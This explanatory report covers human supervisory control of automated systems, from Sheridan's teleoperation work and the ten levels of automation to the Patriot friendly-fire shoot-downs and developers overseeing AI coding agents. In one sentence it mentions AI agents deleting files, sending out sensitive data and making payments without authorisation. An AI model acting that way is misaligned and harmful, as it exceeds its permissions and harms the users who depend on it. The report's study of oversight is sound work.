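# Human-in-the-loop control of autonomous systems: what operators do and where intermittent supervision fails

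## What "human in the loop" means

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in running an automated system. Engineers, armed forces, regulators and AI companies all use the phrase, with different meanings. The oldest precise meaning comes from control engineering. A computer runs a machine from moment to moment, and a person gives the computer instructions from time to time, watches what it does and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. Pilots work this way when the autopilot is on, as do staff at chemical plants and power stations, and programmers who give an AI agent a job and look at the result an hour later. The general term for the person in this role, whether a pilot, driver, dispatcher or developer, is operator.

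The phrase now matters in both law and commerce. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and AI agents stop to ask their users for approval (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Whether the person overseeing a system can prevent harm depends on their exact role in controlling it.

### The loop, and where a person can stand

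A control loop is a cycle in which a system senses its state, compares it with a goal, acts, and senses the result. For example, a driver keeping a car in its lane sees the car drifting left, compares its position with the middle of the lane, turns the wheel a little to the right, and looks again. This is a loop because the driver uses the result of each action to choose the next one. Engineers call action without this feedback "open loop". A driver who turned the wheel by a memorised amount with closed eyes would be acting this way.

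A driver who steers by hand is inside the control loop because the steering depends on the driver's eyes and hands. In a car with a lane-centring system, a camera finds the lines, a computer calculates how far the car is off centre, and a motor turns the wheel, many times a second. The computer closes this loop, and the driver moves to a much slower outer loop, choosing the lane, judging whether the system is steering adequately, and switching it off and taking the wheel if it is not. A passenger in a driverless shuttle without any controls is in neither loop, because what the passenger sees cannot affect the steering.

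The outer position is called supervisory control. Engineers adopted it because distance made the inner position unworkable, not mainly to spare people effort.

### How delay pushed the operator outwards

In the 1940s Raymond Goertz and others at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. The operator stood outside a sealed cell and moved a "master" arm, and a "slave" arm inside the cell copied the movement. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who helped define the field, recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that electrical drives and closed-circuit television soon replaced the mechanical linkages, so the operator could be any distance away. The operator of all these machines was still inside the loop, watching and correcting continuously.

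That works only while the picture is current. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. An operator on Earth who steers a robotic arm on the Moon toward a target sees nothing happen at first, keeps pushing, and finds out too late that the arm has gone past. The correction also comes late and overshoots the other way. If the arm also sends back the forces it meets, the problem gets worse, because the delayed force pushes on the hand that is steering. Sheridan notes that this makes the whole process unstable.

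Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between the master control and the slave arm. Without instruction, most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement blind, stopped, and waited for the picture to catch up before moving again. This keeps the arm stable and makes task time predictable from trials without delay. In simplified form, the time is T ≈ T₀ + N × d, where T₀ is the time without delay, N the number of waits and d the delay. Longer blind movements mean fewer waits, but operators can move only as far as they can confidently predict where the arm will end up.

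A year later, one of Sheridan's students tried giving some of the work to a computer at the far end. In McCandlish (1966), *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, the operator used knobs and switches to pick up a simulated block with two fingers and lower it into a narrow hole. Without delay, the three subjects, including McCandlish, averaged 72 to 91 seconds. With a 12.8-second delay, they averaged 230 to 287 seconds. By the formula above, eleven to seventeen full waits would add that much time.

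McCandlish then gave two of the subjects three automatic routines that ran locally and used simulated touch sensors: one grasped and lifted the block, one searched for the hole, and one lowered the block and let go. The operator decided when to call each. At the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third, from 30 to 21 for one subject and from 24 to 16 for the other. They saved one subject almost no time, 207 seconds instead of 210, and slowed the other from 230 to 286. With no delay, the routines made the job take about 50% longer, which the subjects found irritating. Both said the routines made the task much easier at the long delay, and one objected to going back to working without them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two people and a drawing on a screen, but it does show that supervision at this early stage reduced signalling and strain, and that saving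 time would require better routines.

For work on the Moon and beyond, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed in *IEEE Spectrum* a computer-controlled remote unit that could make limited decisions while people supervised it from home base. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, call this one of the most influential ideas in the study of people and robots, and they stress that the robot need not be fully autonomous. It only has to be able to reach some goals by itself, and the person supplies those goals one after another. Sheridan later added a reason unrelated to space. Even with no signal delay, a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when it is about to hit or drop something.

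### Definitions, strict and broad

By 1978, Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks, writing about undersea vehicles, had formally defined supervisory control as a hierarchy with a device at the bottom and a person at the top. The device has sensors, actuators and a computer, and can decide and act by itself only for short periods and under restricted conditions. The person monitors it from a distance and intermittently operates it directly or reprograms it.

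The person can intervene by reprogramming the computer, which keeps running the inner loop under new instructions, or by operating the system directly, which puts the person back inside that loop. Abbink and colleagues quote a related distinction from Sheridan and Verplank's undersea work. People and computers share control when both are active at once, and trade control when one is active and then the other. For example, a driver shares control with a steering system that nudges the wheel while the driver holds it, and a pilot trades control with an autopilot by switching it off.

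The fullest treatment came out of a workshop of nine specialists that the US National Research Council held in 1983. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that the term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The volume gives a strict and a broad definition. In the strict one, operators set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, actuators and the outside world. The computer acts on new information by itself, under what amounts to a blanket authorisation. In the broad one, the computer need only turn raw data into a digested display, or a general command into detailed actions, even if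 it gets no immediate feedback on their effects.

An operator might tell a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt. If the computer turns the wrist through a fixed angle and pulls, without checking whether the nut came loose, it meets only the broad definition. It meets the strict one if it also measures the resistance when it pulls and turns again if the nut still holds. SUPERMAN, an experimental arm at MIT in the 1970s, could run a program of this kind. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, and so may not know whether it is checking its own work. An operator who wrongly believes that it is will look less often than the task needs.

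Sheridan's best-known wording, from 1992, describes one or more operators "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that itself closes the control loop (quoted in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, 2019). In modern practice, operators often give instructions intermittently without continually receiving information. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 19 experienced developers who use AI coding agents. The developers insisted that monitoring was different from just waiting. While the agent worked, some turned to other tasks, and one admitted to watching YouTube. By the letter of the 1992 wording, supervision lapsed during that time because nobody was receiving the information the agent produced, even though the developer could have stopped the agent at any moment.

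### Two computers and five jobs

Sheridan and Hennessy place two levels of computer between the operator and the physical task. The upper one, the human-interactive subsystem, accepts commands from the operator, summarises what is going on and may give advice. The lower one, the task-interactive subsystem, closes the fast loop around one task. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes how the two became separate. At first a person works with their hands, then through displays and controls, then with a computer that processes both. Later the computer becomes able to close the loop for short periods, and engineers split it into two computers connected by a communication channel of any length. One upper computer can then serve many lower ones, and one person can supervise several machines.

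Supervisory control doesn't require an intelligent machine. The simplest example in the 1984 volume is an elevator attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, overriding the few relays that close the door automatically. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer et al., 2016) defines supervisory control more narrowly, as giving very high-level commands to a robot of substantial intelligence. The older usage is more helpful because it defines supervision by who closes the loop and who can interrupt it, so it applies to both relays and language models.

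The two levels are less distinct in a coding agent, because the same language model often interprets the developer's request and writes the progress report (the upper level) and also chooses which commands to run (the lower level). A developer who distrusts the agent's report has to read the changed files or the command log, whereas a plant operator who distrusts a summary can look at a separate gauge.

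The operator's work falls into five functions, which Sheridan and Hennessy treat as a cycle. One example is an operator who supervises an undersea vehicle on a pipeline inspection.

- Planning: the operator decides which stretch of pipe to inspect, how close the vehicle should go and when it should stop.
- Instructing: the operator enters the route and limits into the computer.
- Monitoring: the operator watches the automatic run and makes small adjustments, such as raising the target depth by a metre, without interrupting it.
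- Intervening: the operator breaks into the automatic loop, for instance to steer by hand away from a fishing net, or to stop one task and start another.
- Learning: the operator notes that the current near the seabed pushed the vehicle toward the pipe, and allows a wider margin next time.

Three feedback cycles of different lengths connect these functions. The shortest is within monitoring, where the operator repeatedly observes and adjusts. The intermediate cycle runs from intervening back to instructing, as when the operator stops the vehicle, changes its route and restarts it. The longest runs from learning back to planning and may take days or months. Different faults require different cycles. The operator can correct a small drift with an adjustment, but a snagged vehicle needs new instructions, and a route that keeps leading vehicles into nets needs replanning because closer monitoring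 won't fix it.

The person's share of each function varies between systems. In a nuclear plant, according to the 1984 account, electronics trigger the main safeguards in extreme conditions, while staff take the follow-up actions and handle milder failures entirely. The list of functions has also changed. In *Automation*, Sheridan later added a sixth, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening, which makes sense, since noticing a problem and identifying it are different skills. Park and colleagues needed seven stages for coding agents. Instructing largely merged into planning, because a plan in plain English already works as the instruction. Checking finished work became a separate stage. Learning is now stored partly in files that the agent reads at the start of the next job, rather than only in the developer's memory.

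### In, on and out

In everyday use, "human in the loop" covers nearly all of the above, so writers on automation also use the terms "on the loop" and "out of the loop". In the narrow sense, a human is in the loop when the machine cannot complete an action without a person's input. A human is on the loop when the machine acts unless a person who is watching stops it. A human is out of the loop when no person can affect the action while it is under way. Human Rights Watch applied this three-way division to autonomous weapons in 2012, and it is now used well beyond them. The scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 divides the same range into ten levels.

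These terms do not exactly match the older ones. The driver with lane-centring is on the loop for steering, because the car keeps steering unless the driver acts. A developer whose agent must ask before each command is in the loop for every command, but is still a supervisor in Sheridan's sense, since the agent chooses the commands and reads the results. Being "in the loop" in the narrow sense means giving or refusing permission, while being inside the control loop, as a driver steering by hand is, means doing the sensing and correcting oneself.

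Mitchell and colleagues trace three separate histories of the phrase, which add to the confusion. In aviation, the human in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential acts, above all the use of force. In machine learning, the human labels data or rates outputs to improve a model, and need not have any control over what the finished model does. An ordinary user of an AI agent now has all three roles: watching for mistakes, approving actions and, through the record of those approvals, perhaps supplying training data for the next version.

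"Out of the loop" also has two meanings. In the weapons debate, it means that nobody can affect the action. Aviation psychologists use it for a pilot who has full authority over the aircraft but has lost track of what the automation is doing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Humanwashing* by distinguishing control loops from information loops. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go out to actuators. People in an information loop, as in "keep me in the loop", receive news but normally aren't expected to act on it, like an office worker who is copied on every email but may control nothing. A pilot can drop out of the information loop and still have every control.

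### The objection that there is no loop

Wilson and colleagues also argue that the phrase is false for most of the AI systems that now make decisions about people. Unlike a control loop, a decision system usually does not return to its starting point. For example, a bank may use a model to score loan applications from data supplied by the applicant, an employer and a credit bureau. A clerk confirms the score, and the bank sends a letter. The outcome does not flow back to those sources in any form that would correct the decision, so the clerk is one step in a line. Calling the clerk "in the loop" evokes the reassuring image of a robot with a person at the controls. Wilson and colleagues call this practice humanwashing, on the model of greenwashing.

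Wilson and colleagues also see a legal motive for it. On their reading, European data protection rules grant important rights to access and explanation only when a decision rests solely on automated processing. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Companies therefore had reason to put a person in the process and say little about what that person did. Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better decision, either. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. This result is about average accuracy, so a human reviewer might still stop the rare disastrous case.

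Wilson and colleagues accept only one kind of loop in AI, the learning loop, in which people correct a model's outputs and the corrections improve the model. They add that learning loops are not meant to provide oversight, and that such systems are far from deployment in high-stakes settings.

This criticism seems right for loan scoring and similar systems, but it is too sweeping for AI in general. Even a recommender system gets some feedback, since the user's clicks and ratings change what it offers next. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* maps such a system onto Sheridan's diagram, with the list of recommendations as the display and the user's feedback as the control. AI agents are a much clearer exception. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message, then edits and tests again. Because it senses, compares, acts and senses the result,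 it forms a control loop under the strict definition of 1984, closed through a real environment. A person who can interrupt or redirect it is a supervisor in the full engineering sense. When the same language model answers a question in a chat window without tools, it produces an answer and stops, so any loop runs through the reader.

The objection still has some force, though, because the agent can compare its work only with what it can measure. Tests may pass while the program does something its owner never wanted. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues said that a plan cannot capture everything, that the agent fills the holes by guessing, and that in review they look for "the gap between my intent and the result". No sensor measures that gap, so the loop from result to intention still passes through a person and stays open while that person is not looking.

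Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who encounters the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect. This advice applies whether or not the system contains a true loop.

### Four questions for any system

Because the labels are imprecise, it is safer to describe an arrangement by four properties. The first is who or what closes the loop, that is, senses the result of one action and chooses the next. The second is what the person can change: the goal, the settings, a single action, or only an on-off switch. The third is what happens if the person does not respond. The fourth is the time budget, the interval between the first sign of a failure and the moment when nobody can prevent its harm.

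Here are the answers for a cruise control that holds a set speed, a robotaxi whose remote staff respond to its requests for guidance but do not drive it, and a coding agent.

| | Cruise control | Robotaxi with remote help | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who closes the loop? | The computer for speed, the driver for steering | The car | The agent, as far as its tests and tools reach |
| What can the person change? | The set speed; the driver can also brake or switch off | The car's reading of a situation, or its route | The plan, the permissions, the code itself; the developer can also stop the run |
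| What happens if the person is silent? | The car holds its speed | In traffic it drives on; at a question it waits or pulls over | It carries on, or waits if it has asked for approval |
| How much time is there? | Seconds | A second or less before a crash, minutes at a blocked road | From under a second to days, depending on the action |

Cruise control is the simplest case, and even there the driver has little time to act. A car at 110 kilometres per hour approaching a lorry doing 80 closes the distance at about 8 metres per second. The cruise control does not respond to the lorry, because it senses only speed. If the gap is 50 metres, the driver has six seconds to notice and brake. This is a human on the loop with a short deadline, which is tolerable because the driver is already watching the road to steer.

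The in-on-out scheme classifies types of action, so the robotaxi can fall into more than one category. When it stops at a flooded street and requests permission to go around, the remote worker is in the loop because the car will not proceed without an answer. When a child runs into the road, the same worker is out of the loop because the event is over before the worker can see the video and respond. A company's claim that its cars have human oversight may therefore apply to the first case without covering the second.

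A coding agent's actions can cover the whole range of time budgets in an afternoon. An edit to a private copy of the code leaves hours or days, because the developer can read it and discard it before anyone uses it, so a failure to respond does little harm. Mitchell and colleagues list other actions that agents have taken or might take, such as deleting files, sending out sensitive data and making payments without authorisation. A command of that kind may finish in a fraction of a second, too quickly for even a developer watching the screen to stop it. The developer can influence such actions only beforehand, through the plan and the permissions, or at an approval gate, where the agent stops and waits for a yes or no.

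## Deciding what the person does and what the machine does

Designers settle most of an operator's job when they choose which tasks to automate. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, traces how the advice on this choice changed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better, and proposed assigning tasks accordingly. Jordan objected in 1963 that people and machines complement each other, so designers should plan for them to do tasks together instead of comparing them. Designers mostly did not follow Jordan's advice, and by 1970 Alphonse Chapanis was recommending that the machine do anything it could.

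That rule leaves the person with whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate. Hawley and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. The person may have too much work, or so little that their attention fades. The leftover tasks may also be unrelated. An operator who handles three unrelated steps of a twelve-step process never learns how the whole process works, and so can't easily run it when the machine stops.

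Designers often have less freedom than they would in theory, because managers and safety requirements settle some allocations in advance. Hawley and colleagues give the example of nuclear missiles, which nobody would let a computer launch without human consent. For the remaining allocations, designers need a way to describe the range between fully manual and fully automatic control.

### Ten levels, and the step from consent to veto

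Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the scale that engineers still cite most. Later versions vary a little in wording. Closely following the one Sheridan published in 1992, the levels are:

1. The person does everything, without help.
2. The computer lists the possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
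5. The computer carries out that action if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts by itself, ignoring the person.

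The biggest change for the operator is between levels 5 and 6, where the person goes from being in the loop to being on the loop. At level 5 the machine needs the person's consent to act, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it. From level 7 upwards the person is out of the loop, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out later.

Requiring an operator's consent can be less safe than giving them a veto. Suppose a hospital pump calculates that a patient needs a different dose while the nurse is in another room. At level 5, the patient stays on the old dose until the nurse returns and approves the change. At level 6, the pump gives the new dose unless the nurse vetoes it within 30 seconds. Waiting for consent protects the patient if the calculation is wrong, but harms them if it is right and the change is urgent. The choice of level therefore depends on whether a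 wrong dose or a delayed one would do more harm, and on how often the pump miscalculates.

A veto also works only if the person has time to use it. If the nurse needs 40 seconds to reach the bed, read the display and judge the dose, the 30-second window is too short for the nurse to stop it. The pump is then in effect working at level 7, even though the designer's label hasn't changed.

### Four functions instead of one

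A single level of automation for a whole system hides differences between its subtasks. Miller and Parasuraman, cited in the online reference text *Autonomy*, point out that automation scales suit individual subtasks best and that one number for a whole system is an average. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already divided the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

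Take two imaginary air-defence systems. The table scores each function from 1 (the person does it all) to 10 (the computer does it all).

| Function | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 9: radar finds and tracks objects | 9: radar finds and tracks objects |
| Analysing it | 9: the computer identifies each object | 1: the operator identifies each object |
| Deciding | 4: the computer suggests one target | 6: the computer picks a target and allows a veto |
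| Acting | 2: the operator aims and launches, with little help | 8: the computer aims and launches |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

The average is crude because the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily the same size as the step from 5 to 6. But calling both systems "level 6" involves the same simplification, even though the operators' jobs are very different. In design A, the operator chooses and fires but relies on the computer to identify the object. In design B, the operator spends the shift identifying objects and has only a short time to stop the launch once one is marked hostile.

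The two designs also fail differently. If the computer in design A mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the operator has to doubt a label that is usually right. In design B, only the operator can make that mistake, for example when tired, and the computer will then act on it quickly.

In the model by Parasuraman and colleagues, the designer chooses a level of automation for each function by first considering its effects on the person. A given level might overload the operator, weaken their grasp of the situation, lead them to trust the machine too much, or let their skills fade. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a failure would do. Hawley and colleagues explain that the model can justify keeping a person active even where full automation would, in theory, perform better.

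In air defence, these criteria favour a high level of automation for gathering information, since no person can match radar. Analysis is harder to settle, because a crew facing dozens of objects needs help identifying them, but one wrong label can get a friendly pilot killed. A reasonable compromise is to have the computer identify objects and show its evidence, and have the crew check any label that would lead to a launch. The right level for decisions depends on the target, because the crew may have time to approve a launch against a slow aircraft but only to veto one against a ballistic missile.

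An experiment with a simulated combat task supports leaving the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots worked manually, with full automation, or with partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were highest in manual work. In a monitoring task, pilots responded faster under partial automation than under full automation. Making the final decision seems to have kept them more alert. The partial design left identification to the computer, as design A does, so the result doesn't show that pilots would catch a wrong label.

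### Sharing a task and trading it

Levels describe a division of work at one moment, but many systems change the division as they run. Hawley and colleagues point out that sharing control, where the person and the computer are both active at once, raises a different design question from trading it, where they take turns. Sharing requires deciding which parts of the task each does, while trading requires deciding when each takes over. A driver using cruise control shares the driving with the computer. The crew of a Patriot, a US Army missile system, trades control when it switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to defend against a ballistic missile.

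Sharing control keeps the person busy with the task, so they have less to catch up on if the machine fails, but they give up much of the rest that automation was supposed to provide. Trading control gives them a break but requires a handover. The choice is still open in road driving, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents it as a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

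Some systems let the operator change the allocation during the task, which engineers call adaptive automation. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which it worked better than a fixed allocation. The operator must then also decide how to divide the work.

### Who the person is

The division of work also depends on which person the designer has in mind. In 2003 Jean Scholtz, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguished five roles that people take toward a robot. For a delivery robot on a pavement, they might look like this:

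- The supervisor watches the whole fleet and sets its goals.
- The operator corrects one robot's behaviour, by adjusting its software or steering it directly.
- The mechanic repairs a broken wheel or sensor.
- The peer works alongside the robot, for instance by loading parcels, and can give it commands within the task.
- The bystander has no training and no authority, but makes the robot stop by stepping in front of it.

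Scholtz uses "operator" more narrowly than this report has so far, where the word also covers the supervisor. One person may fill several of these roles in an hour, and each role requires different information. A supervisor needs only a fleet map, someone steering a single robot needs its camera picture, and a bystander mostly needs to be able to tell which way the robot is about to move.

People often confuse three human roles in the operation of automated cars. A safety driver sits in the car during testing, watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. A remote assistant, like the robotaxi staff described earlier, responds to the car's requests for help but does not drive it. A remote driver steers and brakes over a video link, and so is back inside the control loop and faces the same signal delay as operators of distant robotic arms. A delay of several seconds is tolerable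 for a remote assistant if the car can wait safely, but not for a remote driver, because a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 14 metres in one second. The roles also carry different legal duties.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In the Patriot system, the machine does the analysis and the person has only a brief chance to influence the decision. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars the Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". The operator could intervene, but the system did not need approval to fire. They also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, especially in the 2003 Iraq war, and attribute them to the system misclassifying what it was tracking.

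On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. Its crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry also found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, after mistaking the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

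The crew that shot down the Tornado had more than a veto. They decided whether to fire, which is consent, or level 5, on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This didn't save the Tornado, because the crew relied on information from the same system that had mistaken the aircraft for a threat. To catch the error, they needed a second source of evidence, such as a working identification signal or a radio link to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were flying.

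Automatic mode leaves the operator even less time to intervene. Suppose the system classifies an object as a ballistic missile when it is 30 kilometres away and approaching at one kilometre per second, so that it would arrive in 30 seconds. If the interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before that, the operator has 15 seconds to notice the object, doubt the label, find evidence against it and stop the launch. Removing automatic mode could weaken the defence against real missiles, since they allow no more time than false ones and the Patriot's successes against missiles came in that mode. Better identification would help in both cases, as would limiting automatic fire to objects whose speed and path no aircraft could match.

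### What more automation costs when it fails

Many researchers think the Patriot is an example of a general rule that the more a machine does, the worse people cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this idea the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". On this view, more automation improves performance while it works and worsens performance when it breaks down.

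They base this mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level within a function or automation of a later function. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation and by results, treating two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings matched, from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order), and averaged these scores across experiments.

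The average was +0.51 for routine performance, from 16 experiments. It was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, from nine experiments. Situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing and will do next, also tended to fall as automation increased. These figures show the direction and consistency of the effect but not its size, so −0.34 doesn't mean that people did 34% worse.

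The pattern was strongest where automation went beyond helping to analyse a situation and began to help choose an action. There the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments in the group had measured such performance. It is plausible that this step matters, because people who choose actions themselves have to keep thinking about the situation, but there is little evidence for a sharp boundary.

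Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of the 18 experiments tested students on simple laboratory tasks. Only four tested anyone else, and only two of those clearly tested people in their own line of work, one with air traffic controllers and the other with airline pilots. Of these two, only the study of controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect of automation on that performance.

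Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts came from work in nuclear control rooms. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four simulator studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators unfamiliar with this kind of automation dealt with faults. The researchers searched the records and found 17 moments when a crew had probably lost track of the plant. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In another study, computerised procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on performance during failures, workload or situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that most participants in that study were engineers rather than licensed operators, that they worked alone, and that they didn't have to use the computerised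 procedures.

In the strongest of the four studies, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures at four degrees of automation. They found neither the predicted drop in performance after a failure nor the predicted change in workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

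Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks or gives bad advice. In the study, the automation guided crews through procedures for a pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve failed to close. More help from working automation might well make a broken valve easier to handle. They also point out that the study had only eight crews, so it could have missed a real effect, and that it did not measure routine performance.

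Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to say which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the questionnaire had picked up differences between scenarios in other experiments. But in the same study, the operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which supports Wickens and colleagues.

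The two sets of results are compatible if they concern different failures. When the equipment breaks and the automation still works, more automation can help, or at least do no harm. When the automation breaks or misleads people, they have to notice this and then do work they haven't been doing. Expertise may also matter, because a licensed crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice what one person misses, while a student in a laboratory has a few hours' practice. To separate these explanations, researchers could give licensed crews a guide that occasionally skips a step or reports a step as complete when it isn't, and measure both routine work and recovery.

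For now, the trade-off is a reasonable warning for designers, especially where the automation may be wrong without any obvious sign, but it can't predict how a trained crew will perform. The Patriot resembles the misleading guide more than the broken valve, because the equipment worked as programmed but the software misidentified the target.

Generative AI extends the problem to people with no training. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that the technology automates all four functions at once for nearly a billion people, and that nobody knows whether the trade-off will be weaker, stronger or different for them. The article describes the earlier evidence as coming only from trained operators, though many of these were students whom researchers had trained for a single task. Even those students had practised the job, whereas someone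 who asks a chatbot for a contract may never have written one.

### Are levels worth using?

Some researchers think that the idea of levels itself misleads designers. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, note that Sheridan's levels specify who may start, stop or interrupt an action, on the assumption that the machine can perform it. They cite Bradshaw and colleagues, who separate two properties that a single scale merges: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs unsupervised but gets stuck under the sofa every day is highly self-directed but not very self-sufficient. Raising its level would reduce human intervention without making it less likely to get stuck.

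Matthew Johnson, who has worked with Bradshaw, extends this argument with coactive design, which is based on the idea that people and robots depend on each other even when the robot is very capable. The designer therefore asks what each needs from the other, and builds the machine to provide it. For the Patriot, the designer would ask what the crew needed to see in order to question a classification, which choosing between consent and veto doesn't answer.

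Goodrich and colleagues also propose measuring capability separately. They define "fulfilment" as the share of a robot's possible courses of behaviour that reach the goal in time. If 90 of 100 equally weighted courses succeed, fulfilment is 0.9, and the other 10 show where the robot needs help. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool can score the maximum of 1, even though it does very little. The score is useful for planning how much help a machine will need, but it covers only the task and conditions the designer specified.

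Some practitioners have also given up on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had trained pilots with a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids separately, in combinations that don't fit a single ranking, so several airlines dropped the hierarchy and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

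David Kaber, a human factors researcher, accepts that the predictions have been unreliable, but defends levels of automation as convenient and as the best guidance researchers can currently offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning recount that he wants to refine the scales and collect better data before considering whether to discard the scales. They reply that after 65 years of imprecise predictions, having no replacement is a poor reason to keep a theory. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also favors refinement and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

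The critics are right that a level can't predict how well people will perform. Designers can still use it to state clearly who must act before a machine does something, provided they give a level for each function and the time available. "Level 5" correctly describes the Tornado crew's power to fire or hold fire. A fuller description would add that the computer had identified the target, and that the crew had about a minute and little independent evidence to check the identification against.

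## Instructing the machine before it acts

Once designers have divided the work, the operator has to tell the machine how to do its share. In supervisory control, the operator gives instructions in batches that are minutes, hours or days apart. Engineers call this intermittent programming, where "programming" covers anything from writing code to entering an altitude into an autopilot. The machine gets no new instructions between batches, so the operator has to anticipate what might happen.

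### Fourteen lines for taking off a nut

The programs for SUPERMAN, the experimental MIT arm, were short enough to read in full, and Brooks and Sheridan explain them command by command in *Superman*. Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's, built the system to find out whether supervisory control would help with undersea work. He added a computer to a master–slave arm of the type developed at Argonne.

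The operator programmed it largely by demonstration, moving the arm to a position, pressing a button to record it, and setting forces and distances with a dial. This is the program for removing a nut, with the commands put into plain English:

| Line | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use relative coordinates | The computer measures all positions from wherever the hand is at the start |
| 2 | Label 1 | Marks the beginning of a half-turn |
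| 3 | Go to recorded position | Places the hand on the nut |
| 4 | Grasp with a set force | Closes the jaws |
| 5 | Go to recorded position | Turns the hand 180 degrees |
| 6 | Move 300 units outwards | Pulls on the nut |
| 7 | If the pulling force exceeds 100, do the next line; if not, skip it | Tests whether the nut is still on the bolt |
| 8 | Go to label 2 | The nut is still on |
| 9 | Go to label 3 | The nut is off |
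| 10 | Label 2 | Marks the steps for trying again |
| 11 | Move 300 units back | Undoes the pull |
| 12 | Open the jaws | Releases the nut |
| 13 | Go to label 1 | Starts another half-turn |
| 14 | Label 3 | Ends the program with the nut in the jaws |

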